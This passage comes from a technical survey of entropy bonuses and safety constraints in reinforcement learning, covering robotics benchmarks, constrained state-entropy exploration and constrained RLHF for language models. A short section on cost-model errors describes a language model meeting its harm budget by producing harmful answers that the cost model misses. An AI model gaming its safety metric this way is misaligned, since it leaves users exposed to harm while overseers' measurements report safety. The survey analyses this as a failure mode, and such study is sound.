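If the two intervals have widths w₁ and w₂ and lead to action values Q₁ and Q₂, the soft value of the intermediate state is

α · log(w₁ · exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ · exp(Q₂/α))

With a suitable choice of widths and terminal reward, this can be any number. The softmax policy in s depends only on the values of the actions there, so choosing those values determines the policy. Setting Q(s,a) = α · log π(a|s) + V produces a target policy π and keeps the soft value of s at V, so the optimal policy in other states doesn't change.

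An agent without an entropy bonus ignores the widths and always chooses the interval that leads to s′. A small added reward offsets the extra step of discounting, so the agent's best policy in the original states is unchanged. Applying the construction to every state gives an MDP in which the maximum-entropy policy has a return as low as that of the worst policy in the original problem, while the best possible return stays the same.

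This is consistent with the limit of α · log n/(1 − γ) on the return lost to an entropy bonus, which holds for n discrete actions. Continuous actions have no such limit, because the construction can make an interval arbitrarily narrow, and the logarithm of the interval's width has no lower bound.

The theorem seems slightly too strong as stated. The proof sets the value of each action in s separately, but the construction can change only the values of the next states. Two actions with the same reward and the same next state therefore always have equal probability. In the toy problem, the construction could move probability between the two halves of the action range but not within a half. The proof works if each action leads to a different next state, which is common in robotics. Even then, it shows only that traps can exist, and experiments are needed to find out whether real tasks contain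 them.

### Vehicles, quadrotors and a robot dog

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC at a temperature of 0.2 with PPO on three control tasks, with five runs each. In the first, a car has to follow a curved track at high speed in a simulation that includes skidding. In the second, a quadrotor has to follow a straight path by setting each rotor's speed separately. The third simulates OpenCat, a small four-legged robot with eight joints. PPO achieved higher returns than SAC on all three. SAC always failed on the realistic quadrotor, although it quickly learned to fly a simplified one that needed only thrust and pitch control.

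SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so this comparison can't identify the cause. Better evidence comes from a second critic, trained on the same SAC data but without entropy in its value estimates. When the car was about to leave the track, these ordinary values were highest in a small region of actions that braked and steered back, and PPO's policy chose an action there. The soft values, which include entropy, were high over a broad region elsewhere, and SAC's policy steered further off the track. The pattern was the same for the quadrotor, where SAC applied too little thrust to stay up. The ordinary values were higher for actions with more thrust from the back rotor, which PPO also favoured.

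The team then modified SAC to switch between the two critics. In each state, the new algorithm, SAC-AdaEnt, compares the soft and ordinary values of several sampled actions and uses the ordinary values if the two sets differ too much. The table gives average returns, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Method | Car | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, temperature 0.2 | −2,004 (868) | −475 (245) | 3,484 (324) |
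| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 (637) | −667 (233) | 2,572 (901) |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 (725) | −248 (45) | 3,285 (958) |

The improvement on the quadrotor is fairly convincing, but on the car it is about as large as the spread between runs. Adjusting the temperature automatically helped on the car and hurt on the quadrotor, which makes sense if the right amount of entropy differs between states. Zhang and colleagues don't propose SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, since comparing values across a large action space is difficult. Their similarity measure, the cosine of the angle between two lists of action values, is also a weak test when the values are large. For example, (−100, −101) and (−101, −100) have a cosine of 0.99995 even though they rank the actions in opposite order.

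SAC beat PPO on three other tasks. In one, a wall stands between the agent and its goal. Because the agent earns reward for getting closer, PPO got stuck in front of the wall, while the entropy bonus led SAC around it. On the standard hopper, SAC leaned forward at a point in training when the ordinary values favoured a more stable pose, and this riskier pose eventually led to faster hopping. The same bonus made some of Massiani and colleagues' hoppers stand still, but those hoppers had a large added penalty for falling, and most trained at higher temperatures.

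Preferring states with more good actions can also hurt performance where nothing is dangerous. Flavin and Sen (2026), in *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, include a shooting task in which the agent loses points each round for every remaining target. They attribute SAC's poor results there to its objective, which penalises moving into states with fewer good actions. Each hit presumably leads to such a state, because it removes a target worth aiming at.

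### Which states count as failures

In both 2025 papers, the agent gives up reward to reach states where it can act more freely, but the papers differ in where those states are. Massiani and colleagues either forbid every action that leads out of the viability kernel or penalise failure heavily enough to approximate such a ban, so the agent has more freedom away from the boundary. Zhang and colleagues leave the dead end available for a modest loss of reward, and the agent has more freedom there than on the path to success.

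Neither paper makes this comparison, but it can be checked on the toy problem. Suppose a designer forbids only the worst outcome, which carries a penalty of 20. In the good state the agent must now stay between −0.1 and 0.1, which it almost always did anyway. The soft value remains −0.61, and the agent still goes to the dead end 57% of the time. No penalty on this outcome, however large, can help. If the designer also counts the dead end's outcome as a failure, the dead end becomes unviable, the ban covers every action that leads to it, and the agent always goes to the good state. An additional penalty of about 7.3 in the dead end works nearly as well, reducing the probability of going there to 0.001.

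The earlier example of the braking car has the same structure. At the last point where the car can stop, a safe policy must brake, so it has no entropy there. Beyond that point, if every crash carries the same penalty, the car can choose randomly between braking and holding speed, which earns an entropy bonus of up to 0.69 per step at a temperature of 1. The penalty formula from earlier accounts for this bonus.

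Whether the toy agent heads towards danger also depends on how bad the dead end is. Precise actions are risky if something disturbs them. If the agent aims for 0 in the good state and uniform noise of up to 0.2 is added, it misses the safe interval half the time and averages −9.5, so the dead end, which always gives −1, is much better. The two choices are equally good when the noise limit is about 0.11. If −20 stands for a crash and −1 for a cancelled trip, the entropy bonus steers the agent away from danger, as Massiani and colleagues would predict. It steers the agent towards danger only if the cancelled trip is the failure to avoid.

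Excluding hopeless states does not keep the agent out of safe but useless states, such as standing still, so the temperature still has to be low enough for the agent to do its task. The two papers give conflicting advice on this. Massiani and colleagues discourage the common practice of lowering the temperature during training if robustness matters, while the results of Zhang and colleagues favour less entropy in states that require precision.

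Some later methods explicitly restrict reward maximisation to states from which the agent can stay safe. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) uses two objectives, both with an entropy term. Where the agent can stay safe, the method maximises reward over feasible actions only. In all other states, it ignores reward and minimises a reachability measure of constraint violation, though the agent can still act randomly.

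*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) reaches a related conclusion without an entropy bonus. It studies robot policies that choose short blocks of movements from camera images and instructions. Checking only whether each block is immediately safe removes unsafe shortcuts but keeps "safe dead ends", harmless movements after which the robot can no longer complete the task safely. To remove these dead ends, the method also weights each block by how much of the policy's probable future remains feasible. This resembles counting future safe actions, but includes only futures in which the robot completes the task safely.

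### Robust returns and safe behaviour

Claims that entropy makes a policy "robust" often refer to a result by Eysenbach and Levine (2022). *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* proves that maximum-entropy policies keep a high return under certain changes to the rewards or the dynamics. Massiani and colleagues instead want a policy to keep satisfying a constraint when its actions are noisier than in training. A policy can have either property without the other. For example, a delivery robot could keep its average earnings high on icy roads but sometimes hit pedestrians.

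The result for changed rewards treats the entropy bonus as protection against an adversary who alters the rewards after seeing the policy. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, spell out which changes are allowed. In the simplest version, with one choice between two actions at a temperature of 1, the adversary can lower the rewards by Δ₁ and Δ₂ as long as

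exp(Δ₁) + exp(Δ₂) ≤ 2

A negative Δ raises a reward. The adversary can therefore lower either action's reward by at most 0.69, however much it raises the other's. This covers small errors in the rewards, but not an action that unexpectedly causes a crash that lowers the reward by 100.

Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound on the return under changed dynamics, and they don't claim that entropy is the best way to make a policy robust. Ashlag and colleagues prove that no entropy bonus can equal the loss of return under the worst change in dynamics. If every action in every state earns the same reward, changing the dynamics can't change the return, so the bonus would have to be zero. Because an entropy bonus depends on the policy and not on the reward, it would then have to be zero for every reward function.

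They also prove that an entropy bonus can make the worst episodes arbitrarily worse, at any temperature. Suppose an agent can stop, with a return of 0, or continue to a state with ten equivalent actions. Each action loses 100 1% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average loss of 1. Without an entropy bonus, the agent stops. At a temperature of 1, continuing has a soft value of −1 + log 10 = 1.30, so the agent continues 79% of the time, and the worst 1% of its episodes average a loss of 79. If the rare loss were 10,000 and small gains in the other episodes kept the average at −1, the agent would continue just as often, but the worst 1% would average a loss of about 7,900.

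In experiments, policy entropy protected agents better against some changes to their environment than others. Ashlag and colleagues trained agents to cross an empty grid and then added obstacles. When small obstacles were scattered evenly over the grid, agents trained with an entropy bonus reached the goal more often than agents trained without one. They had more trouble with a large wall across the usual route, because a policy-entropy bonus typically makes an agent vary its actions around a single main route, which gives it little experience of any other.

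## What changes when the entropy rewarded is that of the states visited?

An agent can act very randomly and still see little of its environment. If a robot in a long corridor steps left or right at random 100 times, it usually ends up within 10 positions of where it started. Some algorithms therefore reward the entropy of the states the agent visits, which is highest when the agent spends equal time in every state. Researchers mainly use this objective to let an agent explore before it has a task. Safety limits are especially important here because the objective gives the largest reward for visiting states the agent has rarely visited, including hazards it has avoided.

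### Random actions and even visits

*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) describes a state with three actions, two of which lead to the same next state. Choosing uniformly among the actions gives the highest action entropy, 1.10, but the agent then reaches one next state twice as often as the other, and the entropy of the next state is 0.64. If the agent instead chooses each duplicate action with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/2, action entropy falls to 1.04, while the entropy of the next state rises to its maximum of 0.69.

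Another experiment used a four-room grid in which the agent starts at the bottom right, the goal is at the top left, and the action set contains many copies of "right". With 35 copies of "right" and one each of the other three moves, a uniformly random agent moves right 92% of the time. As the number of copies grew, soft actor-critic stayed near the start and failed to reach the goal. A version that rewarded the entropy of the next state reached it.

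The entropy of the next state looks only one step ahead, so Baram and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for the entropy of all visits. The occupancy measure gives that entropy directly. Multiplying it by 1 − γ makes it add up to 1, so that μ(s) is the share of discounted time the agent spends in state s, and the state entropy is

H(μ) = −Σₛ μ(s) · log μ(s)

A policy can have high state entropy without any randomness in its actions. A robot that always moves clockwise around a ring of rooms has an action entropy of 0, but over a long run it spends equal time in every room.

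Some methods instead use the entropy of state-action pairs, which equals the state entropy plus the policy's average action entropy. Duplicate actions then affect the objective again. If the agent can divide its time among the pairs in any way, it maximizes this entropy by spending equal time on each, so it spends twice as long in a room with four actions as in a room with two.

### Exploring four rooms under a limit

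Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, proposed state entropy as a goal for an agent that has no reward signal. The agent can later use what it has learned on whatever task it receives. But an agent with a task has no reason to visit hazards that lie off its route, whereas an explorer has a reason to go everywhere. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, give the example of a power network, where unlimited exploration could cause a blackout. The constrained problem is to

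maximise H(μ) subject to Σ μ(s,a)·c(s,a) ≤ d

where d now limits the average cost per step.

Suppose a robot can divide its time among four rooms in any way, but one is hazardous and the designer limits time there to 10%. Without the limit, the robot spends 25% of its time in each room, and the entropy is log 4 ≈ 1.39. With the limit, it spends 10% in the hazardous room and 30% in each of the others, and the entropy is 1.31.

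A little extra time in a room raises the entropy at the rate −log μ(s) − 1. At the optimum this rate, minus the price λ in the hazardous room, must be the same everywhere, or the robot could gain by moving time from one room to another. The −1 cancels, which leaves

−log 0.1 − λ = −log 0.3

so λ = log 3 ≈ 1.10. Raising the limit from 10% to 11% therefore adds about 0.01 to the entropy.

At any other penalty λ, the robot spends a fraction 1/(1 + 3e^λ) of its time in the hazardous room. Reducing that fraction to 0.1% requires a penalty of 5.8. As with action entropy, no finite penalty reduces it to zero, so only a ban keeps the robot out altogether.

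### Why a fixed reward does not work

At the optimum, the reward in every room is −log 0.3 ≈ 1.20 after subtracting the constraint penalty. If these values were used as a fixed reward, all four rooms would tie and every policy would be optimal. If one room's reward were slightly higher, the best policy would spend all its time there. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that in some MDPs no fixed reward has the same set of solutions as entropy maximisation, because any fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy and no deterministic policy maximises entropy in those MDPs.

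An ordinary Bellman update also fails, because it calculates the value of an action only from what happens afterwards, while the entropy gained by entering a room depends on how often the policy visits that room in total. Recalculating the rewards after each change of policy is not enough. If the robot spends 40% of its time in one room and 20% in each of the others, the reward −log μ(s) is 0.92 for the first room and 1.61 for the others. The best policy for those rewards never enters the first room, so that room has an infinite reward at the next update.

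Hazan and colleagues avoid this by changing the policy gradually. Their algorithm estimates how often each state is currently visited, finds the best policy for the resulting rewards, and adds it with a small weight to a mixture of all earlier policies. The mixture approaches the maximum entropy because entropy is a concave function of the visit frequencies, though not of the policy's probabilities. Zahavy and colleagues treat this method as one case of a game in which one player keeps changing the rewards and the other learns to maximise them. Both guarantees apply to an average over policies.

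In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) replace this loop with a Bellman-like update for unconstrained exploration in a known, deterministic environment. The update combines the values of the state-action pairs that can follow a given pair with the values of those that can precede it, so the agent needs to know how it could have arrived as well as where it can go. They also argue against discounting in exploration. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the weight, so rooms far from the start have little effect on the objective.

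### Even on average or even in each run

A robot that picks one room at random each morning and stays there all day visits the rooms evenly on average, but sees only one room a day. Under the 10% limit, it could spend one whole day in ten in the hazardous room. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, therefore study the expected entropy of the visits within a single run. A deterministic policy that uses the history of visited states can achieve the maximum, but one that uses only the current state generally cannot. They also prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard.

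*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) uses yet another definition, the sum of the entropies of the agent's position at each step. If the robot on the ring always starts in the same room, its position at every step is certain, so this sum is 0.

### Constrained Entropy Maximization

Yang and Spaan developed Constrained Entropy Maximization (CEM), an early practical algorithm for the constrained problem. It maximises the state entropy over episodes of fixed length and limits the undiscounted cost, because some costs, such as the charge an electric vehicle draws from its battery, count equally whenever they occur.

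In each round, the agent runs its policy for a batch of episodes. CEM then makes the usual primal-dual update of the Lagrange multiplier. Next, it takes gradient steps on the entropy minus the cost weighted by the multiplier, stopping when the distribution of visited states moves too far from the old one. The policy step uses discounted cost, which is less noisy over long episodes, but the multiplier update uses undiscounted cost.

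With continuous states, the agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so CEM measures the distance from each sampled state to its k-th nearest neighbour in the sample instead of counting visits. Large distances mean the agent has spread its visits widely.

The tests covered five simulated tasks, from navigation with two state variables to a car with 56, with ten runs each. MEPOL, a method that maximises state entropy without a constraint, explored widely but broke the safety limits. SAC-Lagrangian with the reward set to zero, which leaves only action entropy to maximise, met the limits but explored poorly on three of the tasks, even with an added bonus for states far from their neighbours. Only CEM explored well and ended within the limits. The difference between action and state entropy could explain SAC-Lagrangian's poor exploration, but Yang and Spaan also describe the SAC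 agents as too cautious, so it may not be the only cause.

They then used the learned policies to guide agents on two later tasks. An agent guided by CEM's policy earned high rewards quickly and stayed safe during training. An agent guided by the SAC policy was safe but learned less than one that started from scratch. MEPOL's policy led to fast learning with no clear gain in safety. That result is weak evidence of how well MEPOL's policy works as a safety guide, because the team switched off the recovery mechanism, which hands control to the guide when the learner starts to act unsafely.

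CEM's convergence argument is incomplete because the paper assumes that each policy update comes close to the best distribution of state visits for the current Lagrange multiplier, without proving that gradient steps on a neural network achieve this.

### A penalty method with a guarantee for the final policy

*Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves that a primal-dual method called PDPG converges. After T updates, its average shortfall in the objective and its average constraint violation are both at most of order T^(−1/3). A pessimistic version, which tightens the constraint slightly, reduces the average violation to zero. But these bounds on averages do not guarantee that the last policy satisfies the constraint.

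Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, drop the multiplier and maximise the entropy of state-action pairs minus β times the squared excess over the limit. Each update of their method, PGP, has three steps:

1. Run the policy for a batch of episodes and estimate the occupancy measure.
2. Calculate how the penalised objective would change with a little more time on each state-action pair, and use these numbers as temporary rewards.
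3. Take one ordinary policy-gradient step for the temporary rewards, using the same batch.

In the four rooms with β = 10, the robot starts with 25% of its time in each. The excess is 0.15, so the temporary reward for the hazardous room is 2 × 10 × 0.15 = 3 lower than for the others. This difference shrinks as the excess does, and the robot settles at 13.7% in the hazardous room. With β = 100 it settles at 10.5%, and with β = 1,000 at 10.05%. A squared penalty always leaves the result slightly over the limit.

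The main theorem shows that, for a target error ε, the last policy's expected entropy is within ε of the constrained optimum and its expected violation is at most ε. The policy is therefore only guaranteed to be nearly feasible. The bound on violation is an average over training runs, so up to one run in ten could exceed the limit by 10ε or more.

The guarantee requires β of order 1/ε and about 1/ε⁶ episodes, so halving the error takes 64 times as many episodes. Wolf and colleagues consider this pessimistic. In their grid world, batches of eight episodes were enough, although the theory requires batches of order 1/ε⁴ episodes.

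The proof assumes that the policy is a softmax with smooth scores and that small changes in the occupancy measure correspond to unique, small changes in the policy's parameters. Wolf and colleagues verify this for a table of scores when every state has some chance of being the starting state. Yang and Spaan consider exploration pointless in that case, since the agent can reach every state without effort. A neural network with more parameters than there are state-action pairs cannot meet the uniqueness condition.

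Another assumption is strong duality, meaning that some finite Lagrange multiplier would enforce the limit. Wolf and colleagues note that this is weaker than Slater's condition, and state that for a linear limit one feasible policy is enough to guarantee it. The four-rooms example with a limit of zero is an exception, because no finite multiplier keeps the robot out. Replacing log μ with log(μ + σ), a smoothing they also analyse, makes a finite multiplier sufficient, about 9 when σ is 0.0001.

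### How often the late policies were feasible

Wolf and colleagues compared PGP with a tuned version of PDPG on two tasks: a grid with four holes, and a cart that has to swing a pole upright while staying within a marked stretch of track. The table gives the share of policies from the end of training that met each criterion, over ten runs on the grid and five with the cart.

| Criterion | PGP | PDPG |
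|---|---|---|
| Grid, violation at most 0.1 | 97% | 65% |
| Grid, violation at most 0.01 | 92% | 51% |
| Cart, violation at most 0.1 | 97% | 70% |
| Cart, violation at most 0.01 | 94% | 53% |
| Cart, swing-up lasting over 60 steps | 86% | 42% |

PDPG's cost kept oscillating around the limit. Noise and the delay between the policy and the Lagrange multiplier are more likely causes than ties between policies, which cannot be the reason because the entropy makes the best distribution of state visits unique for every value of the multiplier.

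The tolerances on the grid are looser than they look. The cost is 50 in a hole and −0.001 on any other tile, and the average must not exceed 0, so the agent may spend about one step in 50,000 in a hole. A violation of 0.1 corresponds to one step in 500, a hundred times the formal limit. The cart results pool many policies from only five runs, so a single failed run could lower a percentage by 20 points. The theory also doesn't cover these results, because it applies only to finite sets of states and actions.

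The value of β mattered little once it was large enough to enforce the limit. Raising it from 0.005 to 100 on the grid mainly lengthened training, from about 2,200 epochs to 10,000. The method also handles limits on quantities other than cost. In a third task, a point robot had to explore while keeping its state visits close to those of a reference policy that always heads for the centre. Relaxing this limit led the robot to cover the space more evenly.

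CEM and PGP both correct violations only after they occur, so the agent can enter hazards while it learns to avoid them. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a safeguard for agents that explore to learn a task. The agent tracks its accumulated cost during each episode and can switch to a known safe policy, whose future cost it estimates pessimistically. An agent without a task could use the same safeguard, but the designer would have to supply the safe policy before exploration began.

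## How do these constraints apply to training language models?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe this as an MDP in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible token. Transitions are deterministic because choosing a token always adds it to the end of the text.

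Reward and cost usually come from two separate neural networks, which are trained on human judgements and score only the finished answer. A whole answer can therefore be treated as one action chosen from a very large set. In the two-route example, the short route corresponds to a helpful but harmful answer, and the long route to a harmless but less helpful one.

### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. A single preference has to cover both helpfulness and harm, which can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for a crime are more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

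*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) was the first paper to treat this as a constrained problem. Annotators labelled each answer safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm, and ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% on a single overall preference.

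Dai and colleagues trained the cost model on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The rankings show which of two answers is more harmful, and the labels set the zero point, so that unsafe answers score above zero and safe ones below. They wanted every answer to score at most zero, but considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and used the usual multiplier update.

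They applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, collecting new answers and labels each time. From the second round on, they also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. The share of answers that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness improved too. The new data contributed to this, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the multiplier. A comparison with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, is better evidence, because none of them balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

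Several later methods keep this structure and change one part of it:

- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to prompts with images.
- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) asks for high confidence that the average cost really is within its limit.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.
- *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) changes the updates of policy and multiplier to damp their oscillation.
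- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights alone and applies the trade-off while the model writes.

### Staying close to a reference model

RLHF also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from just before this stage of training. The penalty discourages answers that exploit flaws in the reward model, and it helps to preserve fluent language. It is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

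KL = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y is an answer and π_ref is the reference model. If the reference gave n answers equal probability, the divergence would be log n minus the policy's entropy. Penalising divergence would then be the same as rewarding entropy at temperature β, so the entropy bonus is a special case.

To find the best policy, separate the two logarithms. For one prompt, the objective is the policy's average of r − λc + β·log π_ref, plus β times its entropy. That is the soft Lagrangian with an extra term in the reward, so the softmax formula gives

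π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r(x,y) − λ·c(x,y)) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the version without a reward, in which π_ref·exp(−λc), rescaled, is the closest distribution that meets the cost limit. Answers with the same cost keep their relative probabilities.

In the two-route example with β = 1, the odds of the short route are the reference model's odds times exp(4 − λ). The table shows how the multiplier λ needed to meet a budget of 0.2 depends on the reference model.

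| Reference takes short route | Short route with no multiplier | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 5.39 |
| 10% | 86% | 3.19 |
| 1% | 36% | 0.79 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0 |

Using a reference that takes the short route 1% of the time lowers the multiplier from 5.39 to 0.79, but training on reward alone would still raise that rate from 1% to 36%. The benefit also depends on β. With the 1% reference, the multiplier is 4 − 3.21β, so at β = 0.02 it is 3.94, almost as high as with no reference.

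*Safe RLHF-V* adds the divergence penalty to the cost as well as to the reward, a common implementation detail that slightly weakens the constraint. The penalty's total weight becomes β(1 + λ), which grows with the multiplier λ. However high λ goes, the odds of a harmful answer can then fall by at most a factor of exp(Δc/β), where Δc is the answer's extra cost. With β = 1 and a reference policy that takes each route half the time, the two-route agent could never reduce its probability of taking the costly route below 27%. The effect is negligible when costs are several points and β is small.

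### What a limit on the average allows

Peng and colleagues call the main weakness of Safe RLHF "safety compensation," in which safe answers offset unsafe ones when costs are averaged. Suppose a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

Costs in the earlier examples were never negative, so a budget on expected cost also limited the chance of a high cost. When costs can be negative, that limit no longer holds, and enough very safe answers can offset almost any number of harmful ones.

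A limit on the average rate of harm also tends to concentrate harm on particular prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the harmful answer earns 4 more reward than the harmless one on the first prompt and 8 more on the second. The reference model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time on both, and β is 1. A single multiplier of 3.86 brings the average to 20%, but the model answers harmfully 1% of the time on the first prompt and 39% on the second. Limiting each prompt to 20% requires a separate multiplier for each, 0.79 for the first and 4.79 for the second.

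Peng and colleagues measured compensation in models trained with an average limit of zero, and they propose RePO as an alternative. SACPO also uses an average limit.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 91% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.3 | 81% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.9 | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | 4.1 | 54% |
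| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.4 | 91% |

Both Safe RLHF models were well within the limit, but between 9% and 23% of their answers were unsafe.

### Limits for each prompt

RePO replaces the cost c with max(c, 0), so safe answers can't offset unsafe ones. In each batch, it trains the model on reward alone for safe answers and on reward minus λ times cost for unsafe ones. The weight λ rises after every violation, up to a cap, and never falls. Peng and colleagues point out that the usual duality argument is likely to fail here, because a limit this strict may violate Slater's condition. With the divergence penalty, as with an entropy bonus, a finite λ also can't reduce the probability of a harmful answer to zero, so RePO can only approach its goal.

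*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own multiplier. In its safety task, a 7-billion-parameter model is trained to stay close to a helpful but unsafe reference model. Its probability of refusing must be above one threshold on every unsafe prompt and below another on every safe prompt. Some examples may be wrongly labelled or have limits that are impossible to satisfy, so a variant of the method can relax individual limits in exchange for a penalty. Without this relaxation, the multipliers for those examples could keep rising, as the multiplier does for the two-route agent with an impossible entropy floor.

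On test prompts, the worst 5% of violations averaged 0.09, compared with 0.31 under an average limit and 0.32 under a fixed penalty. The model also stayed closer to its helpful reference. In one test, it refused every unsafe prompt with a 5% drop in its helpfulness score, compared with a 9% drop for the other methods at the same refusal rate. In a separate ranking task, tightening the average limit didn't shorten the tail of large violations.

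The same approach was used to train two small models to choose between calling a tool, asking a question, answering directly and reporting that no suitable tool exists. The worst violations were about half as large as under a limit on the average (9.4 against 18), but the average objective was slightly worse. The multipliers are tied to training examples, so nothing enforces the limits on a new prompt, and meeting them there depends on the model generalising.

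*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) limits how often fine-tuning makes a model less safe. The method compares the fine-tuned model's loss on each of 5,000 safe answers with that of a reference model, and allows at most 5% of the losses to rise by more than 0.1. A count of violations has no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with a ramp function. With the paper's settings, the ramp equals 10 times any increase in loss and 0 otherwise. The constraint therefore limits the average increase to 0.005, with decreases counted as zero. This is the same fix that RePO uses, and it prevents an improvement on one example from offsetting a deterioration on another.

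One method adjusts each gradient step as little as possible to satisfy a barrier condition like the one for the braking car, instead of using a multiplier. The study fine-tuned three models on ordinary tasks, with harmful examples making up half the data. On grade-school mathematics, plain fine-tuning of Qwen 3.5 4B raised its rate of harmful answers from 35% to 64% and its accuracy from 17% to 63%. With the constraint, the model ended at 36% harmful answers and 27% accuracy. A limit set relative to a reference model also allows whatever harm that model already does. The Llama model in the study gave harmful answers to 79% of test prompts before this fine-tuning and to about as many afterwards.

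### Limits on the tail and on every answer

A constraint can also apply to the distribution of costs over all answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that puts CVaR into RLHF by maximising the average reward of the worst answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a separate cost. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new model and of a reference model, compares them rank by rank, and requires the total improvement to reach a threshold. A designer can weight the ranks, and putting all the weight on the highest-cost answers targets CVaR.

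The requirement adds up only the improvements at ranks where the new model is better, so large improvements at some ranks can again make up for worse results at others. With equal weights and a threshold of 10, lowering the cost of the safest 90% of answers by 12 gives 10.8, which meets the requirement however high the cost of the other 10% becomes. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee on tail risk requires the gaps at ranks where the new model is worse to vanish, and report that these gaps usually shrink during training.

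In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, the CVaR version gave answers rated safe by the cost model on 97% of test prompts, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% before training with either method. Its costs had a lighter tail than Safe RLHF's but a slightly higher average, and the reward model more often scored Safe RLHF's answers higher. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that neither method had trained on, the CVaR version had a small advantage over Safe RLHF: an independent judge found it less harmful in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%. Tail limits need many samples, since the worst 5% of 100 answers is only five.

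Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for a limit that holds with probability 1. They add the remaining budget to the state, as Sootla and colleagues did for robots, but don't retrain the language model. Their system, InferenceGuard, samples several short continuations at a time. A small critic network uses the model's internal state to predict whether each continuation will lead to an answer within budget and how good that answer will be. The system keeps the best candidates and repeats.

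Like the original method, InferenceGuard requires costs that are never negative. It also takes extra computation for every answer, and the model must produce safe continuations often enough for the search to find one. InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers within a budget of 10 on Alpaca-7B and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been trained with Safe RLHF. The theorem applies to an optimal policy, and the 9% of failures on Alpaca-7B show how far a learned critic and a limited search can fall short of one.

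### Errors in the cost model

A constraint limits the measured cost, so the language model can stay within its budget by giving answers whose harm the cost model misses. Training favours these answers. If the cost model underestimates an answer's cost by δ, the formula above multiplies that answer's odds by exp(λδ/β), which is about 22,000 when λ = 2, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. Errors are common enough for this to matter, since Dai and colleagues' combined cost model classified 86% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe and ranked 70% of pairs correctly.

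Peng and colleagues evaluated the results above with the same cost model they used for training, which favours their method. When GPT-4 judged the RePO version of Alpaca-7B on a different mix of prompts, it rated 72% of answers safe instead of 96%. This was still higher than the 51% for Safe RLHF.

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, distinguishes errors in how the scorer ranks answers, which affect the policy update, from errors in its average score, which affect the multiplier update. The multiplier update compares that average with the budget ε, so if the scorer overstates the true rate of harm by b, the true rate is ε − b once the multiplier settles. If the scorer instead understates the rate by 5 percentage points, a 10% budget results in a true rate of 15%.

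Han trained a small vision-language model with two budgets of 10%, one for helping with harmful requests and one for refusing harmless ones. The scorer, another open model, gave a refusal rate of 18% where the labelled rate was 2%. With that 16-point error, meeting the refusal budget would have required a true rate of −6%, which is impossible. The refusal multiplier kept rising, so it pushed the model away from refusing even though the model hardly refused anything. Han corrects the scores used for the penalty and the multiplier with a calibration curve fitted to a few hundred labelled answers. The table gives averages over three training runs, with harm measured on 1,037 adversarial prompts.

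| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Budgets, raw scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
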